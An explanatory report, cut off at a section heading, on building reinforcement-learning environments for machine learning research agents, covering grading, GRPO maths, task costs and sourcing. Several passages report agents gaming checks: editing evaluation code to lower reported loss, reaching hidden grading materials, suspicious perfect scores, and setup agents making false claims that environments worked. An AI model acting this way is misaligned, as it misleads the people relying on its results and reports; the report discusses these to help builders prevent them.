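# Building training environments for long-horizon machine learning research agents

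## What a training environment for a research agent consists of

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. It writes a command or some code, a computer runs it, and the model reads the output before choosing its next step. A machine learning research agent mostly changes the code that trains a model, runs it, and checks whether the resulting model improved. Developers can improve such an agent through reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many tasks, a grading program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make whatever led to high scores more likely. According to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI laboratories for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, OpenAI began the current wave of this training with its o1 model, which learned from maths and coding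 problems with checkable answers. Laboratories have since added other kinds of tasks, including AI research.

The environment is everything the agent acts in (files, tools, data, hardware), together with whatever determines the effects of its actions. A task is an objective inside that environment, and its grader is the program, model or person that scores the agent's result. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from first action to final score. Barber and Denain note that some people in the industry use "environment" to mean a single software container with one task, while others mean a collection of containers with many tasks. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) includes the scoring rule in its formal definition of an environment, alongside the hidden states, the permitted actions, the rule by which actions change the state,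 and the observations the agent receives. Separating the task from the environment is more useful for counting costs, because one set of files and hardware can sometimes support many tasks.

### One task from start to finish

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) is a small public example of such an environment. Its repository has three main files. The first prepares the data and measures results, and nobody edits it during the work. The second, `train.py`, contains a small language model and its training code, and the agent may change any of it. The third is a page of plain-language instructions. Each experiment trains for exactly five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), which allows about twelve experiments an hour.

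The agent's aim is to lower the validation loss, a measure of how badly the trained model predicts text that the script kept out of training. Karpathy expresses it in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of that text.

*1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with firmer limits and a published baseline. The dataset is about a million characters of Shakespeare, and the agent's model may train on 90% of it. The baseline, a working solution that comes with the task, is a four-layer model that scores 3.438 bits per byte. Guessing uniformly among the 65 characters in the text would score about 6.02. The agent has one Nvidia A100 GPU and 40 minutes. It can enlarge the model, change how much text the model processes at once or swap the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, but a bigger model that has not finished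 learning when time runs out may score worse than the baseline.

At the start of a rollout of this task, a control program copies the data, the instructions, the baseline and the evaluation script into a fresh directory and starts the agent. The agent writes its own training scripts, runs them, reads the losses and tries again. A watchdog stops the agent at the time limit. The control program then picks the best model the agent saved and runs the original evaluation script on it, outside the agent's workspace, to get the official score.

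Even an environment this small needs carefully written rules. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) includes a task prompt for Karpathy's set-up that gives the goal and the scoring command in a few lines and is otherwise mostly rules. A run that crashes, exhausts the GPU's memory, overruns its time or prints no readable final loss counts as a failed experiment, unless the cause is an obvious bug that the agent can fix quickly. The agent may not change the evaluation function, the time budget, the data files or the installed packages. Without those prohibitions, it could lower the reported loss by editing the code that computes it. This would be a simple case of reward hacking, which means obtaining a high score without doing what the task was meant to require.

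Kampa and colleagues made their tasks to compare existing agents, but the same parts can be used to train new ones, which is by far the larger use. One employee of an environment company told Barber and Denain that requests for reinforcement learning outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps ten or twenty to one.

### How a group of scores becomes a training update

A score of 2.9 bits per byte means little to a training algorithm until it has something to compare it with. The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second neural network, typically about as large as the agent's own model, to predict what score to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and the average score of that group serves as the expectation. Each rollout then receives an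 advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes the choices in a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose four rollouts of the Shakespeare task end at the values below, and the grader scores each by how far its value is below the baseline's 3.438. The scores have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.374.

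| Rollout | Final bits per byte | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.438 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −1.07 |
| B | 3.238 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.53 |
| C | 3.038 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| D | 2.438 | 1.0 | +0.6 | +1.60 |

Rollout B beat the baseline, but training still makes it less likely because it is compared only with the other attempts. The advantage usually applies equally to every word the agent wrote in the rollout, so a good idea in the first minute gets the same credit as a wasted half hour afterwards.

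If a pass mark replaces the graded score and passing means getting below 2.5, only D passes. The scores are then 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the advantages are −0.58 for each failure and +1.73 for the success. All four fail if the mark is 2.0, and all four pass if it is 3.5. In both cases every score equals the mean, so every numerator is zero, and so is the standard deviation. In practice, programmers add a small constant to the denominator, as Li and colleagues do, so that each advantage is 0 rather than an undefined 0 ÷ 0. The task then contributes nothing to the update, and its rollouts are wasted.

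Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a more general version of this for pass/fail scores. If k of G rollouts succeed, the size of the update is proportional to √(k(G − k)) ÷ G, which is largest for an even split and zero for a unanimous group. For a task with pass rate p, the chance of a unanimous group is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

If an agent passes a task half the time, eight rollouts will all pass or all fail less than 1% of the time. At a pass rate of 5%, this happens 66% of the time. Using a small model's recorded pass rates on about 215,000 maths problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of the problems would give no signal with groups of eight rollouts. About 11% would give none at any group size they could test, because the model had solved them in all 64 recorded attempts or in none.

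One remedy is to keep sampling. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system that discards unanimous groups and draws new ones until the batch is full. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the expected number of attempts before a task has produced at least one success and one failure as 1 ÷ (p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the pass rate. That is 3 attempts at a pass rate of 50% and about 20 at 5%. *DAPO* reports that its run reached the same performance sooner with the extra sampling, because the slowest responses in a batch determine how long sampling takes anyway. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* objects that such comparisons count learning steps but leave out sampling steps, which can be five times as many. Either view is defensible for maths problems, but the objection is stronger for research tasks, where each discarded attempt may have held a GPU for its full time limit. Twenty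 full-length attempts at the Shakespeare task would take more than 13 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU occupied for one hour) before the first usable comparison.

Environment builders therefore aim for tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, and one suggested retiring a task when its pass rate reaches around 70%. A pass rate of zero also makes it impossible to tell a very hard task from a broken one unless a person has solved it.

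Research tasks with a continuous score only partly avoid the problem. Two training runs almost never end on exactly the same loss, but if every run in a group crashes, they all still get the same score. And if four agents all leave the baseline essentially unchanged, random initialisation will still make their losses differ in the third decimal place. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation stretches those differences into advantages as large as the ones in the table, which produces a full-sized update in an arbitrary direction. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, drops the division, which keeps such noise small.

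### Imitation as the cheaper alternative

Supervised fine-tuning does not need groups of rollouts. Developers choose a good rollout, from a person or a stronger model, and train the agent to reproduce it word by word. One successful rollout is enough, the agent's own attempts don't need to be scored, and the same rollout can be reused in later training. This suits cases where good examples are easy to find but a reliable grader or enough variation between attempts is hard to get. However, imitation has no negative advantages, so it gives the agent no signal about which of its own habits fail.

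Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, compared imitation with reinforcement learning on 22 tasks from past data science competitions. Their smallest model's results would have won medals on 3 tasks before training, 3 after imitating a stronger model's rollouts, and 5 after reinforcement learning. For the middle-sized model, the counts were 4, 4 and 5. These are small differences on a small test, and the comparison was uneven because the imitation runs used examples from 60 tasks while the reinforcement learning runs used 848 synthetic ones. The gap was larger when they tested their largest model on a second benchmark in an unfamiliar scaffold, the program that passes commands and results between model and computer. There, the model produced valid submissions on 71% of tasks before training, 18% after imitation, and 84%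 after reinforcement learning. These results give some reason to use reinforcement learning despite its expense, but they don't yet show precisely how much it adds.

### What one task costs

Reinforcement learning for coding developed on tasks such as fixing a bug. The environment is a code repository frozen at a commit where some tests fail. The agent edits the code, and the grader reruns the tests, which takes seconds on an ordinary processor. The agent can check its own work the same way as it goes. A research task has no equivalent of the unit test. Finding out whether a change to the training script helped requires training the model, both for every experiment the agent runs during the rollout and for the result it submits. Zhou and colleagues measured an average of nearly 200 seconds per execution on competition tasks, so an agent that takes 20 such steps waits over an hour for its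 code to run.

The comparison is easier to keep straight as an identity. For each use of a task in training, meaning one group of rollouts and the update that follows,

cost per task = build cost ÷ number of uses + number of rollouts × (token cost + execution cost + grading cost)

Build cost covers finding the task, making its code run, and writing and checking the grader. Token cost covers the computing the agent needs to read and write text. Execution cost covers the hardware that runs the agent's code, and grading cost covers scoring the result.

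For a bug fix, execution and grading use almost no resources, so nearly all of them go to building the task and generating the text. For the Shakespeare task, a group of eight rollouts that each use their full 40 minutes occupies a GPU for 5.3 hours, and a group of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used, occupies it for nearly 43. The Shakespeare task is also very small for a research task. Kampa and colleagues list time limits of 8 hours for RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, and 24 hours for MLE-bench, which draws on data science competitions. At 24 hours each, eight rollouts use 192 GPU-hours to produce a single comparison, even with only one GPU per rollout.

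Cutting a dollar from the build cost of a task that developers use ten times saves ten cents per use, while cutting a dollar from the execution cost of each rollout saves eight dollars per use with a group of eight. It therefore often makes sense to spend more on construction if that makes each attempt cheaper to run, or if it moves the pass rate out of the range where the attempts in most groups all pass or all fail. At a 5% pass rate and eight rollouts, only about one group in three produces any update, so the rollout cost of each useful update is roughly three times what the identity gives for a single use.

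Execution time also depends partly on the agent. One agent may test an idea on a tenth of the data while another trains to the limit every time. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) accounts for this during training by subtracting a penalty from each score for the time the agent's script took. An average execution time is good enough for most purposes.

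Dollar figures for whole tasks are scarce. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that reinforcement learning uses about $2,400 of compute per task. Barber and Denain compare this with typical purchase prices of $200 to $2,000. The estimate is for tasks in general, not research tasks, and Mechanize has an interest in showing that cheap tasks end up wasting money. Still, it suggests that running a task can cost more than buying it, even before adding hours of model training to each attempt.

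### The software feedback loop

These costs matter beyond the budgets of the companies that pay them because of a possible software feedback loop. In this loop, AI systems improve the algorithms that produce better AI systems, which then improve the algorithms further, and progress continues without more hardware. The loop needs agents that are good at machine learning research, and reinforcement learning on research tasks is one way to get them. But with a fixed stock of hardware, every GPU-hour used for a rollout is unavailable for the experiments that improve the algorithms, and a lower price per task helps only to the extent that it reflects less use of the machines. Do the costs of building, running and grading these tasks slow the training of these agents, and if so, by how much?

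## Turning papers, repositories and datasets into tasks

A research task needs a problem, data, a baseline that runs and a way to score the result. Competition archives, published papers and code repositories already contain much of this material. Environment builders mostly convert it into tasks instead of inventing new ones, and they increasingly have language models do the conversion.

### Competitions

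The website Kaggle hosts machine learning competitions. An organiser supplies a dataset and a metric, entrants submit predictions for examples whose answers they can't see, and a leaderboard ranks them. A finished competition therefore has nearly everything a task needs, including the scores of many human entrants.

For *MLE-Dojo*, Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) converted more than 200 competitions into tasks for training and testing agents. They took 68 from MLE-bench, 74 from the DSBench benchmark and 75 from Kaggle's site, removed duplicates, and assigned 150 to training and 50 to evaluation. They chose lightweight, moderately difficult competitions that many people had entered, and dropped seven from MLE-bench that were unavailable, too large or tied to particular software packages.

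Kaggle may never release the answers to a competition's official test set, so Qiang and colleagues divided the available data into new training and test portions. They also stored a copy of each leaderboard to rank agents against people. That ranking is only approximate where the test portion is new, because the people earned their scores on different examples.

Conversion can also introduce faults. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) uses 30 of the MLE-bench tasks and identifies four competitions whose preparation scripts could make the task impossible or let an agent cheat. Such a fault distorts one result in a benchmark, but in reinforcement learning an agent may meet the same task hundreds of times, and training will teach it to cheat if cheating scores well.

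A few hundred competitions are not many for training, and builders have started to automate task creation. *MLExpert* (2026) describes a team of agents that filter past competitions, work out the data's structure, build the tasks and repair the ones that fail. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) reports 5,758 tasks from three sources, one of which is Kaggle's collection of ordinary datasets. These datasets were never used in a competition, so they need new objectives. *Frontis-MA1* extends MLE-Smith, a pipeline that automatically turns datasets into tasks, and notes that the quality of such objectives varies more.

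Competitions are a good source of machine learning engineering tasks but a weaker source of research tasks. The entrant with the best predictions wins, so an agent can do very well by combining known methods, without a new idea.

### Published papers with the method removed

A typical methods paper states a problem, reports results for some earlier methods and shows how much better a new method does. A builder can delete the new method from the paper's code, leaving a research task with at least one known solution.

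Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built five such tasks in *ResearchGym*. They started with 1,387 papers that major conferences had singled out in 2025. GPT-5 filled in a form about each paper, including whether the code was public and how much GPU memory the experiments needed, and the researchers checked 100 of the forms by hand. They then filtered out theory papers, surveys, papers without public code or data, and papers whose experiments needed more than 24 gigabytes of GPU memory. This left 90 papers. Because they wanted a few deep tasks, they picked only five, on different subjects such as explaining predictions about time series and splitting materials science text into tokens.

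Garikaparthi and colleagues turned each paper into a task by removing its proposed method and keeping the data, baselines and evaluation scripts. They checked that the remaining code ran and contained no hints of the solution. Then they put the method back and confirmed that it came close to its published scores. This last check shows that a solution better than the baselines exists and that the grader recognises it, so if every agent later fails, the task is hard rather than broken. They call reliable grading the main bottleneck in adding more tasks, since each grader has to reproduce the original paper's evaluation faithfully.

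An agent running on GPT-5 attempted each task three times, with one A100 GPU, 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt. It beat the strongest supplied baseline in 1 of the 15 attempts. The tasks divide into 39 sub-tasks, usually the same problem on different datasets, and the agent completed an average of 26.5% of them.

Even the one success, on the time series task, was mixed. The task has two versions of its main metric. On one, the agent scored 0.589, against 0.448 for the baseline and 0.463 for the published method. On the other, it scored 0.525, below the baseline's 0.573. The reported 11.5% improvement is the average of a 31% gain and an 8% loss.

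Two newer agents got broadly similar results, although they had 24 hours and $20 per task. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, averaged 62% of the published methods' scores with GPT-5.2-Codex. Anthropic's Claude Code averaged 24% with Opus 4.5, largely because it produced no valid result on three of the five tasks. By the paper's figures, neither agent beat the supplied baseline on any task, though Claude Code came within about half a percent of it on one.

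These tests date from February 2026 or earlier, and agents have improved since. *JANUS* (2026) describes a later research system that beat every supplied human baseline on 43.3% of the tasks in a different benchmark, MLS-Bench-Lite. The two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty, but current agents could probably do better than 1 in 15.

The tasks' difficulty also matters for training. Garikaparthi and colleagues did not try to train on them because only the best models made any progress. At GPT-5's success rate of 1 in 15, all eight rollouts in a group would fail to beat the baseline 58% of the time. Its one success was on one of the five tasks, and its 12 runs on the other four all failed.

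*Scientist World* (2026) automates the construction of these tasks. Its agents reproduce a paper's experiment, using the paper's code if it is public and writing their own if not. They turn the reproduction into a task and then audit their work, for example by checking that the scores match the logs. A new solution has to beat the reproduced result rather than the published one. This avoids targets that are unreachable in the environment, but a careless reproduction makes the target easier to beat. Because thousands of papers are queued, the system limits how much compute it uses on each.

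*RSI-Forge* (2026) reports that most of the environments it accepted had needed repairs, often because the instructions were incorrect or a check could miss failures. Experts reviewed 90 of 180 environments, with one expert per environment, and gave lower ratings for faithfulness to the original paper and for how long the task would stay challenging. In some environments, the agent could reach the hidden grading materials. Because the builders had shrunk the experiments to fit a fixed budget, beating the reproduced baseline did not show progress on the paper's original problem.

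### Existing software and its history

Papers are scarce compared with code. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) propose "replication training", which uses ordinary software as a source of tasks. The agent gets a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. The grade depends on whether the two programs' behavior matches.

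Barnett and colleagues doubt that people can write enough training tasks by hand, and they point to the software on the internet as a source of more. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 maths problems, which would take a person roughly six years of continuous work at five minutes per problem. If a developer used about a thousand times as much compute for reinforcement learning, roughly the amount used to pretrain a frontier model, and reused tasks at the same rate, they estimate it would need tasks worth something like 10,000 years of human work. This estimate scales up from maths problems, where nearly all the compute goes into generating the model's own text. Research tasks also use compute to run experiments, so the same amount of compute would cover fewer of them.

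Parts of machine learning would suit replication training well. For example, an agent could write an optimiser from its description, and the grader could compare the optimiser's output with an existing library's in seconds, without training a model. But an agent graded on an exact match can't score higher by improving on the original, and it doesn't have to choose what to build. Barnett and colleagues admit that good tests take substantial engineering effort, that the tasks are somewhat artificial, and that the resulting skills would probably fall short of open-ended human ability. They work at Mechanize, so they have a commercial interest in the forecast that developers will need vast numbers of environments.

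Developers already use similar methods. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes agents that pick out a function in an existing codebase, turn its observable behaviour into a specification and build a task around it. The agents don't need a bug report or any other record of how the code was developed. In *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), the agent has to generate an entire repository, and the real project's tests check the result.

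A laboratory's own commit history is closer to research, because each commit is a change that someone working on model training wanted. *Learning to Commit* (2026) takes commits from an internal repository of reinforcement learning code. A script first removes trivial commits, such as those that alter fewer than ten lines, and a language model judges which of the rest are substantial. The model then uses the commit message and the changed code to write a request for each change, in the style of a bug report. The aim was to teach an agent the conventions of one repository, but the same steps would produce training tasks. They would not produce a complete grader, because a commit shows what changed and that reviewers approved it, but not necessarily how much it improved the trained model.

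Getting a codebase to run takes a lot of work, so it is worth getting more than one task out of it. *POSEIDON* (2026) derives four types of task from each working scientific workflow, whereas an earlier project, D3-Gym, turned each workflow into a single end-to-end task.

### Tasks that a model writes

Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) went furthest in automating the process. In *ML-AutoResearch*, GPT-5 invents the task, writes its code and tests it.

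The pipeline first has GPT-5 propose topics, such as detecting anomalies in tables, 20 at a time. GPT-5 is given the earlier topics so that it doesn't repeat them. For each topic, it writes a description, chooses a metric and suggests a dataset. The pipeline searches for that dataset on Hugging Face, a public library of models and datasets, and takes the closest match. If nothing is close enough, it drops the topic. Otherwise it fetches a few example rows so that GPT-5 can write code for the dataset's actual columns. Topics such as game theory need no dataset and skip the dataset steps.

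GPT-5 then writes the starter code, including a working baseline, and an evaluator that prints a score. It is instructed to make the task run in under 30 minutes on one Nvidia A6000 GPU and to keep the baseline simple so that the agent has room to improve on it.

Next, GPT-5 attempts its own task. The task passes if the attempt ends without an error and the evaluator returns a finite number. Otherwise, the pipeline randomly chooses a repair, in which GPT-5 rewrites the code using the error log, or a restart, in which it writes the code again without the log. Cai and colleagues found that a mixture works best, because repairs alone tend to get stuck on a flawed design and restarts alone throw away useful progress. If the task still fails after a set number of rounds, the pipeline drops it.

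Of 1,000 topics, 914 had a valid dataset or did not need one, and 555 became verified tasks. GPT-5 then attempted each of those up to 256 times:

| Result of GPT-5's attempts | Tasks | Share of the 555 |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently beat the baseline | 175 | 31.5% |
| Beat the baseline in some attempts | 185 | 33.3% |
| Valid results, but never beat the baseline | 123 | 22.2% |
| No valid result | 72 | 13.0% |

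GPT-5 therefore never improved on the baseline in 195 tasks. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks reach the limits of its ability. That may be true of many of the 123, but the other 72 could equally be broken. They passed because one run finished cleanly, and no person or reference solution showed that they were solvable. *SETA* (2026), which generates tasks for agents that work in a command line, has a separate agent audit any task that every rollout fails. A common cause of these failures is a test that enforces a convention the instructions don't mention.

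The verification also doesn't test whether a task is worth solving. A task can pass with a trivial question, an unsuitable metric or a baseline that any standard model would beat. If the training score recorded only whether an attempt beat the baseline, a model like GPT-5 would get useful comparisons mainly from the 185 tasks with mixed results, which is fewer than one in five of the original topics. A graded score would make more of the tasks usable.

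Cai and colleagues used the tasks for imitation, not reinforcement learning. They collected about 34,000 GPT-5 rollouts and kept 17,000. The filter that worked best kept only rollouts that beat the baseline, so the student models had no examples from the 195 hardest tasks. They also dropped rollouts longer than 32,768 tokens, about 35% of the total, although a long-horizon agent has most to learn from long attempts. Each rollout had its own GPU, so if the average one took just half an hour, collecting them all would have used about 17,000 GPU-hours. Running the tasks therefore probably cost more than writing them.

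The students were open-weight Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. On MLGym, a benchmark of 13 machine learning tasks, imitation raised each model's combined score by 5.7%, 9.1% and 5.9%, respectively. These figures come from testing one trained copy of each model three times. When Cai and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, the two larger models gained 4.4% and 4.0%, about the same size as the variation between trained copies.

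Much of the improvement came from producing valid results more often. The 8-billion-parameter model did so in 21 of 39 runs before training and 38 afterwards, while the largest model's count rose from 29 to 38. This is useful, but it is not evidence of better ideas.

Some of the scores are also suspiciously high. In several of the paper's side experiments, agents scored exactly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, two standard image classification benchmarks. The main CIFAR-10 results for the two larger models are consistent with two perfect runs and one failure. Even the best published classifiers misclassify some of these images, so the agents may have found the test labels or a flaw in the scoring. The paper does not explain the results.

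On a second benchmark, MLAgentBench, the largest model's average rose from 0.13 to 0.42, though its three runs ranged from 0.21 to 0.58. The experiment is fair evidence that generated tasks can teach a small model to run experiments and respond to the results. It doesn't test whether the tasks would work for reinforcement learning, which Cai and colleagues name as the natural next step.

### What generated tasks leave out

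In all these tasks, the agent gets a question someone else has chosen, along with a dataset, a metric and a baseline to beat. A working researcher first has to decide which problem is worth a week of GPU time. The tasks fix the question in advance because the agent's work has to be graded. Garikaparthi and colleagues excluded theoretical and analytical papers because judging them takes an expert. Their memory limit also ruled out the large training runs that matter most to AI laboratories.

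Automatic construction seems to narrow tasks further. The clearest measurement comes from physics, where *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) compares 37 tasks curated by experts with 47 that a pipeline generated from papers and an expert then reviewed. The same agents averaged 1.88 rubric points on the curated tasks and 3.07 on the generated ones, probably because, according to the paper, the generated tasks had a narrower scope and needed fewer chains of expert judgement. The Claude models ranked the same on both sets, so the easier tasks were still good for comparing agents, though they may be less good for teaching judgement.

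Builders have few ways to detect this kind of loss. Li and colleagues found that methods for checking an environment's correctness are well established, but ways to measure its diversity, complexity and faithfulness to real work have been studied much less.

Sometimes a task leaves room for open-ended work, but the agent ignores it. The published solution to the materials science task in ResearchGym involved collecting thousands of documents and training on them. The agents could have done something similar, but they always wrote text-matching rules instead. On another task, more than 20 runs followed the same basic recipe, although the agents gave their methods different names. This limits reinforcement learning, which can only reward an approach that at least one rollout in the group has tried.

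Tasks built from papers, repositories and datasets also give agents little practice at spotting misleading results. In real research, an apparent improvement may come from a bug, a lucky random seed or test data that leaked into training, and much of a researcher's skill lies in noticing this. In a task with a sound grader, the final score shows whether an improvement is real, so the agent doesn't have to judge that itself. Long tasks do contain some misleading evidence by accident. In one ResearchGym run, Claude Code saw that a training log had stopped updating, decided that the output was probably delayed, and waited for hours on a process that had crashed. Such a mistake lowers the final score, but that score also reflects everything else in the rollout. Builders could plant faults deliberately, much as some software pipelines insert bugs for an agent to fix. They would then have to grade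 whether the agent noticed the fault, which is harder than measuring accuracy.

### When the model has already read the answer

Tasks based on published work are also prone to contamination, because their solutions are often public. A language model may have been trained on the winning entry to a competition, the paper behind a research task or the source code of a program it is supposed to replicate. Contamination inflates benchmark scores, and during training it rewards the agent for remembering a solution instead of finding one.

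Building tasks from recent papers reduces the chance that a model has already been trained on the solutions, but only for a while. Garikaparthi and colleagues chose papers from 2025, which were probably published after the training data for the models they tested was collected. They also restricted web searches to pages from before October 2024 and blocked 160 addresses connected with the papers, including copies on other sites. These restrictions don't help if the solutions are in a model's training data, and all five may be in the data of any model trained on material from 2025. Builders therefore have to keep replacing tasks of this kind.

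Garikaparthi and colleagues have some evidence on how much knowing the solution helps, because they also ran the GPT-5 agent with a short description of the withheld method's main idea. The agent still beat none of the baselines. On a reinforcement learning task, its plan described the right method, but the component meant to generate extra training data never produced any, and the score was under 2% of the published one. For agents at that level, the main difficulty was implementing the idea. However, a model may have memorised the original code and settings, which the hint did not include. Contamination will also matter more as agents get better at implementation, because finding the idea will then be a larger part of the remaining difficulty.

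A newly generated task has no published solution of its own, but it may use a dataset that appears in hundreds of papers. It can also overlap with the benchmark that developers later use to measure progress. Cai and colleagues found no eight-word sequence shared between their tasks and the two main test benchmarks, and only 6 of their 555 tasks were even moderately similar in meaning to a test task. *Frontis-MA1* excludes competitions that appear in MLE-bench. *MLE-Dojo* took 68 competitions from MLE-bench, and its evaluation set holds only 50 competitions, so its training set probably includes some of the 68. An agent trained on that set would need a test other than MLE-bench.

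Private code avoids most of these problems. A model can't have read a repository that its owner never published, unless the owner trained the model on it. *Learning to Commit* also splits its commits by date, so the agent learns only from commits older than any in the test. AI laboratories have an advantage over outside builders because they can turn years of their own unpublished training code and experiments into tasks.

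## Making a research codebase run again

A task built from a paper or a repository needs code that runs and roughly reproduces the published result, because the grader will compare the agent's work with that result. Old software of any kind can be hard to install, but research code has further problems.

Research code may have needed to work only once, on its authors' machines, so it may lack the tests, fixed package versions and users reporting broken installations that maintained software usually has. *AstaBench* (2025), a collection of research tasks for agents that includes some of these repositories, notes that each one has its own problems and that the next error is very hard to predict. Papers also leave out settings. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) needed a compute estimate for each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers and could take it directly from the paper for only 20.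 Some code depends on operations compiled for a particular kind of GPU. Because training involves randomness, two correct runs can give different scores, so there is no exact output to check against.

### From a commit to a running baseline

The builder first chooses which commit, or exact saved version of the code, to use. The newest commit may not be the one behind the paper. In that case the code still runs, but the model has the wrong architecture or the score is off. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that turns a paper's repository into a package others can rerun. For one paper, HELIX, the released code did not match the published architecture. An agent working from that code restored the architecture but kept the wrong batch size and learning rate. The system later found a revision in the repository that matched the paper and took the settings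 from there.

The next step is to choose versions of Python, the packages, the GPU driver and CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on GPUs. If the authors listed packages without versions, the installer may fetch releases that came out after they ran the code. Installing the newest releases from before the commit date is a reasonable first guess. A missing package causes an import error immediately, but a problem with a package that has compiled GPU code is harder to catch, because the package can import normally and fail only when training calls it.

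*ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by having four agents set up 44 recent research repositories from scratch. Depending on the agent, the installed framework could detect the GPU in 80–93% of repositories, but the repository's own training or inference code ran on one GPU in only 42–49% of those that supported single-GPU runs. In one repository, the image-processing package `mmcv` appeared to be installed but lacked its compiled operators. One agent spent 12 minutes there and built an 11.7-gigabyte environment without fixing the problem. Three of the four agents also made between 16 and 20 false claims each about their finished environments, mostly that something worked when it didn't. These agents ran on models from 2025, so newer ones may do better, but a builder should still run the code instead of trusting the agent's report.

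The third step is to obtain the data and any model weights, and to check their licences. A public repository without a licence doesn't automatically permit redistribution, and a dataset's terms may rule out commercial use. Salunkhe and colleagues treated anything behind a paywall, a sign-up form or a permission request as unavailable. A faulty data loader is harder to notice than a dead link. In one of the repositories that Wang, Meng and colleagues repaired, the loader silently gave all 10,000 validation images the same label. The repair lowered the model's validation loss from 8.9 to 2.3, which matched the paper.

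The builder then puts everything in a container, a package of system files, libraries and code that behaves the same way on other machines. Downloads often time out during this step. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided many such failures in *daVinci-Env* by preparing base images for each Python version and keeping local copies of the repositories. A container can also depend on a fix that someone made by hand and never wrote down, which nobody notices until they rebuild the container. The system in *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) therefore replays its build script in a fresh environment before accepting the result. *RepoLaunch* (2026) adds a command for rebuilding the code after edits, which a research agent will need whenever it changes a compiled component.

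Running the baseline often reveals missing steps between the program's output and the number in the paper. One repository in *ReproBridge* lacked the script that produced the paper's main table, and the paper didn't explain how to combine four distances. An agent summed them and reported 60, but the correct figure was their average, 15. When the code breaks, a small repair is usually safer than a rewrite. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that agents succeeded 95% of the time when they fixed the specific cause of a failure and 68% of the time when they rewrote the code from scratch.

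### How many seeds a comparison needs

A single run can't show whether the baseline matches the paper. The builder has to repeat it with different seeds, the numbers that determine random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the training data.

Wang, Meng and colleagues had five people rerun each experiment on separate servers, with help from coding agents. They accepted a published score if it fell within this range:

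mean of the five results ± 2.78 × s × √(1 + 1/5)

Here, s is the standard deviation of the five results, and the range always extends at least 1% of the mean on either side. Of 1,463 results from 36 papers, 70% passed. Another 12.5% ran but gave a different number, 12.7% could not run because of faulty code or missing files or dependencies, and 4.4% needed hardware that was unavailable or access that was restricted.

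This test can confirm a baseline without confirming the improvement a paper claims over it. Suppose the baseline's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points between seeds, and the paper claims its method adds 0.6 points. Five runs with that spread give a range of about 1.5 points on either side of the mean, two and a half times the claimed gain.

Comparing one run of the baseline with one run of the method doesn't help much either. If both vary by 0.5, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or 0.71. Even if the gain is real, the baseline would win about 20% of the time. With n runs of each, the standard deviation of the difference in means falls to 0.5 × √(2/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.6, with a 5% risk of declaring a difference when none exists, the builder needs

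n = 2 × 0.5² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.6² ≈ 10.9

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The calculation gives 11 seeds for each version, or 12 after allowing for the standard deviation being an estimate. With six seeds, an observed gap of 0.6 would count as significant, but a real gain of that size would produce a significant gap only about half the time.

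The comparison therefore takes 24 training runs instead of 2. On one GPU per run, that is 24 GPU-hours if each run takes an hour and 192 if each takes eight. Detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many seeds, so a gain of 0.3 would need about 44 seeds for each version.

The builder needs to measure the baseline only once per task, but the same noise affects every rollout. If the baseline's mean is already known precisely, detecting a gain of 0.6 in an agent's solution takes about six runs, or 48 for a group of eight rollouts. With only one run per solution, an agent that changes nothing has a 12% chance of scoring at least 0.6 above the baseline's mean by luck. In a group of eight such agents, there is a 62% chance that at least one does, and training will then reinforce whatever that agent did. The builder can reduce the number of runs needed by choosing tasks whose possible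 gains are large compared with their noise.

### Removing the answer and testing the task

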